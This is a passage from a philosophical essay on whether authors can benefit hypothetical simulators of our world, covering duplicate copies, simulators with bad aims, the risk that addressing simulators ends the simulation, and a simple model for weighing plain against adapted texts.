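m × [1 − (1 − r)^(n/m)].

With 1,000 copies, this gives the following numbers of groups.

| Chance that simulators notice each essay | 1 group | 10 groups | 1,000 groups |
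|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If simulators notice everything, only the number of groups matters. If they hardly ever notice anything, each copy adds its own small chance of being noticed, and it makes almost no difference which group is running it, because no group is likely to notice the essay twice. Repetition within a group is then no problem, but the expected benefit is tiny.

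The number of copies therefore matters less for the simulators than for the people around each copy. Suppose ten attentive groups increase the number of simulations containing the author from 1,000 to 1,000,000. If duplicates count in full, he can do a thousand times as much good for his simulated neighbours, but no more for the simulators, because the same ten groups learn the same idea. Having more copies can thus make the simulators a smaller part of what he should care about.

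This weakens the support Dai gets from richer universes. A universe with a million times as much computing power might contain a million civilisations that could use the author's idea, or one civilisation that simulates him a million times. Civilisations that share their findings should also count as one.

Simulators may learn more from near-copies who write slightly different essays than from exact copies. The philosopher Preston Greene notes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that researchers who wanted to know what caused the First World War would have to run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends. Similarly, if authors who read different books and had different teachers keep reaching the same conclusion, simulators have some evidence that it doesn't depend on what one person read. Agreement between exact copies provides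 no such evidence, because they couldn't have disagreed.

### Simulators with bad aims

Tomasik's remaining doubt is that simulators might have values opposed to ours. Dai mentions altruism as one motive for running simulations, but altruists may not be running ours. If we are simulated, our simulators have allowed a great deal of suffering that they could probably have prevented. They may have had a good reason, but it would be rash to assume so.

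An author can't choose which simulators read her essay, but she has some control over what they could do with it. A way to run simulations with less computing power would be as useful to cruel simulators as to kind ones. An argument that simulated people's suffering matters would be more useful to kind simulators, because those who didn't care could ignore it. Many philosophical ideas fall between these two. A better theory of decision-making, for example, helps people pursue their aims more effectively, whether or not those aims are good.

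This is a reason to prefer some subjects over others and to expect less benefit from writing for simulators. It is a reason not to write for them at all only if harm is at least as likely as benefit and at least as large. Ordinary authors face the same problem on a smaller scale, because they can't choose their readers either.

### Could addressing simulators end the simulation?

An author who openly writes for simulators might also do harm by making the simulation useless to them. In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, a column for *The New York Times*, Greene (2019) gave a similar warning about physicists' proposals to look for anomalies in cosmic rays like those that appear in some of our own computer simulations. He compared this to a drug trial, which becomes pointless and has to be canceled if the patients find out who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo. Simulators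 doing research might likewise end a simulation whose inhabitants had proved that they were in one.

The 2020 paper explains why the data would become unreliable. Simulators might want to know how history would have gone if some event had been different. If the inhabitants detect that they are simulated and act differently as a result, their history no longer shows what unsimulated people would have done. The exception would be a simulation designed to study what happens when people find out.

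Greene compares the experiments to checking whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If the gun doesn't fire, you have only weak evidence that it is empty, and if it does, the proof that it was loaded kills you. Similarly, finding no anomalies would show very little, since simulators could have hidden them, and finding some might end the world.

Greene doesn't extend the warning to philosophy. An experiment tests for something that people could observe only in a simulation, whereas philosophers in an unsimulated world would reason in the same way as simulated ones. Bostrom likewise thinks that we should probably avoid any experiment that would settle the question, but that philosophical methods are "immune" to the concern because they wouldn't make simulated and unsimulated histories diverge.

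An essay addressed to simulators should be safe for the same reason. The unsimulated author writes it too, so a simulation without it would be a less accurate copy of the original history. This would not hold if the author were responding to something that only simulated people could see. If a glitch convinced one copy that she was simulated, and she persuaded the rest of the world, history could change in the way Greene describes. She might do better to write a private note, which simulators could still read if they were watching closely.

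In *Don't Fear The Simulators*, Scott Alexander responded to the column by arguing that even the experiments are nothing to worry about. The simulators would need a monitor to notice that we had discovered the truth. A monitor that could follow everything on Earth would know about the experiments years in advance, because "it probably reads the New York Times", and could then correct the anomaly or fake the results. The simulators have presumably also run many other civilisations that thought of the same test. Wondering about simulations is probably a normal stage of cultural development, including in whatever real civilisation they are trying to imitate, so they can't panic every time it happens.

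Alexander worries more that we might use too much computing power, perhaps by running simulations ourselves, but he expects superintelligences to be advising us by then.

One of his readers doubted that anyone would be monitoring us so closely. The reader had run hundreds of thousands of simulations in graduate school and scrapped most of them. A student in that position wouldn't read the newspaper in each simulation, and might only have an automatic check for obvious failures, such as giraffes becoming the dominant species. Another reader replied that we shouldn't assume simulators have our limited resources and attention.

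An author seems fairly safe, because simulators who read everything would see that the essay is ordinary philosophy, and the others won't react to an essay they haven't read. However, the same facts limit how much good the essay can do. Alexander's simulators probably care a lot about the philosophy of simulation, but they have seen many civilisations produce it, so they would be hard to surprise. The busy student would never see the essay.

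Critics of Greene have suggested that simulators might even want us to find out that we are simulated. Suppose there are three levels of reality, and we are equally likely to be on either of the two simulated ones. Then there is a 50% chance that our simulators are simulated too. If they suspected this, they would have a special interest in what happens to civilisations that discover they are simulated, and might end simulations in which nobody seemed likely to discover it. This is speculative, as is the assumption that simulators want us to remain ignorant.

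Even a tiny risk that an essay would shorten the simulation could outweigh its benefit to the simulators, unless a similar chance of lengthening the simulation offset it. Suppose the survival of a simulated world is worth 10 billion units, and the essay would do its simulators 2 units of good. If the essay added a one in a billion chance that they would end that world, the expected loss would be 10 units, five times the benefit. However small the risk, then, the case for writing the essay has to rest on Greene's and Bostrom's point that philosophy causes no divergence, so there is no particular reason to expect the essay to shorten the simulation rather than lengthen it.

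### Choosing between two texts

Suppose an author has written a plain text for ordinary readers and an adapted one that also has simulators in mind. The following numbers are only illustrative. The plain text is worth 10 to unsimulated readers and 1 to simulators, and the adapted text is worth 9 and 3. If w is the weight he gives to simulators and 1 − w the weight he gives to unsimulated readers, the two texts are worth

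plain: 10(1 − w) + w = 10 − 9w

adapted: 9(1 − w) + 3w = 9 − 6w.

With equal weights, the plain text is worth 5.5 and the adapted text 6, so he should publish the adapted one. The two are equal when w, the weight on simulators, is 1/3, and the adapted text is better when w is higher. An author who gave simulators a fifth of the weight would value the plain text at 8.2 and the adapted one at 7.8, and should publish the plain one.

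Only the differences between the texts matter here. If adapting costs unsimulated readers c and gains simulators g, it is worth doing when

w > c / (c + g).

In the example, c is 1 and g is 2. Most of the doubts about helping simulators are reasons to use a smaller g. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the simulators' aims are so bad that helping them does as much harm as it would otherwise do good. Then g falls to 2 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1, and the simulators need more than half the weight. If there is also an even chance that they already know whatever the adapted text adds, g falls to 0.5 and they need more than two-thirds, so Dai's roughly equal weights would no longer be enough.

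Because of repetition, w should depend on the number of separate groups of attentive simulators and not on the number of copies.

The author has more control over c than over g. If he adapted the text so that unsimulated readers lost only 0.2, simulators would need only about 29% of the weight, even with g at 0.5. Any estimate of g is largely a guess, so it makes sense to start with changes that make unsimulated readers lose almost nothing.

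### What adapting could mean

Whether simulators could gain from an author's writing probably depends most on her subject. The obvious candidates are questions that any civilisation might face, such as how to handle philosophical problems it can't yet solve. If two projects would be equally good for ordinary readers, she could choose the one with the more general subject. But she shouldn't abandon a valuable local project for a general one that she would do badly.

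Simulators could also gain from explicit reasoning. Even if they already accept a conclusion, they may want to know how somebody without their training reached it and which steps she doubts. Explicit reasoning would also make the text easier for simple algorithms like those in Dai's plan to classify. It helps ordinary readers up to a point, but few of them want long accounts of approaches that failed. The author can keep these in a notebook instead of the published essay, and simulators who can read her drafts would still have them. If the simulators search only published work, she has lost little.

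The two audiences are most likely to conflict over originality. A clear introduction to well-known ideas can be extremely useful to students but offer almost nothing to simulators who have seen those ideas in thousands of other histories. For simulators, the author should spend more time on thoughts she has not found anywhere else. She shouldn't try to sound strange, or imitate what she imagines a superintelligence would say. If simulators want an independent view, her guesses about their views would be of little use to them.

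Often an author doesn't need to adapt her writing for simulators. A philosopher with a new objection to a common argument about personal identity should explain what the argument assumes, show where it fails and admit what the objection doesn't refute, whether she is writing for her colleagues or for simulators. The nurse with the guide to treating burns also needs only one version, though in her case because no change would be likely to teach simulators anything.
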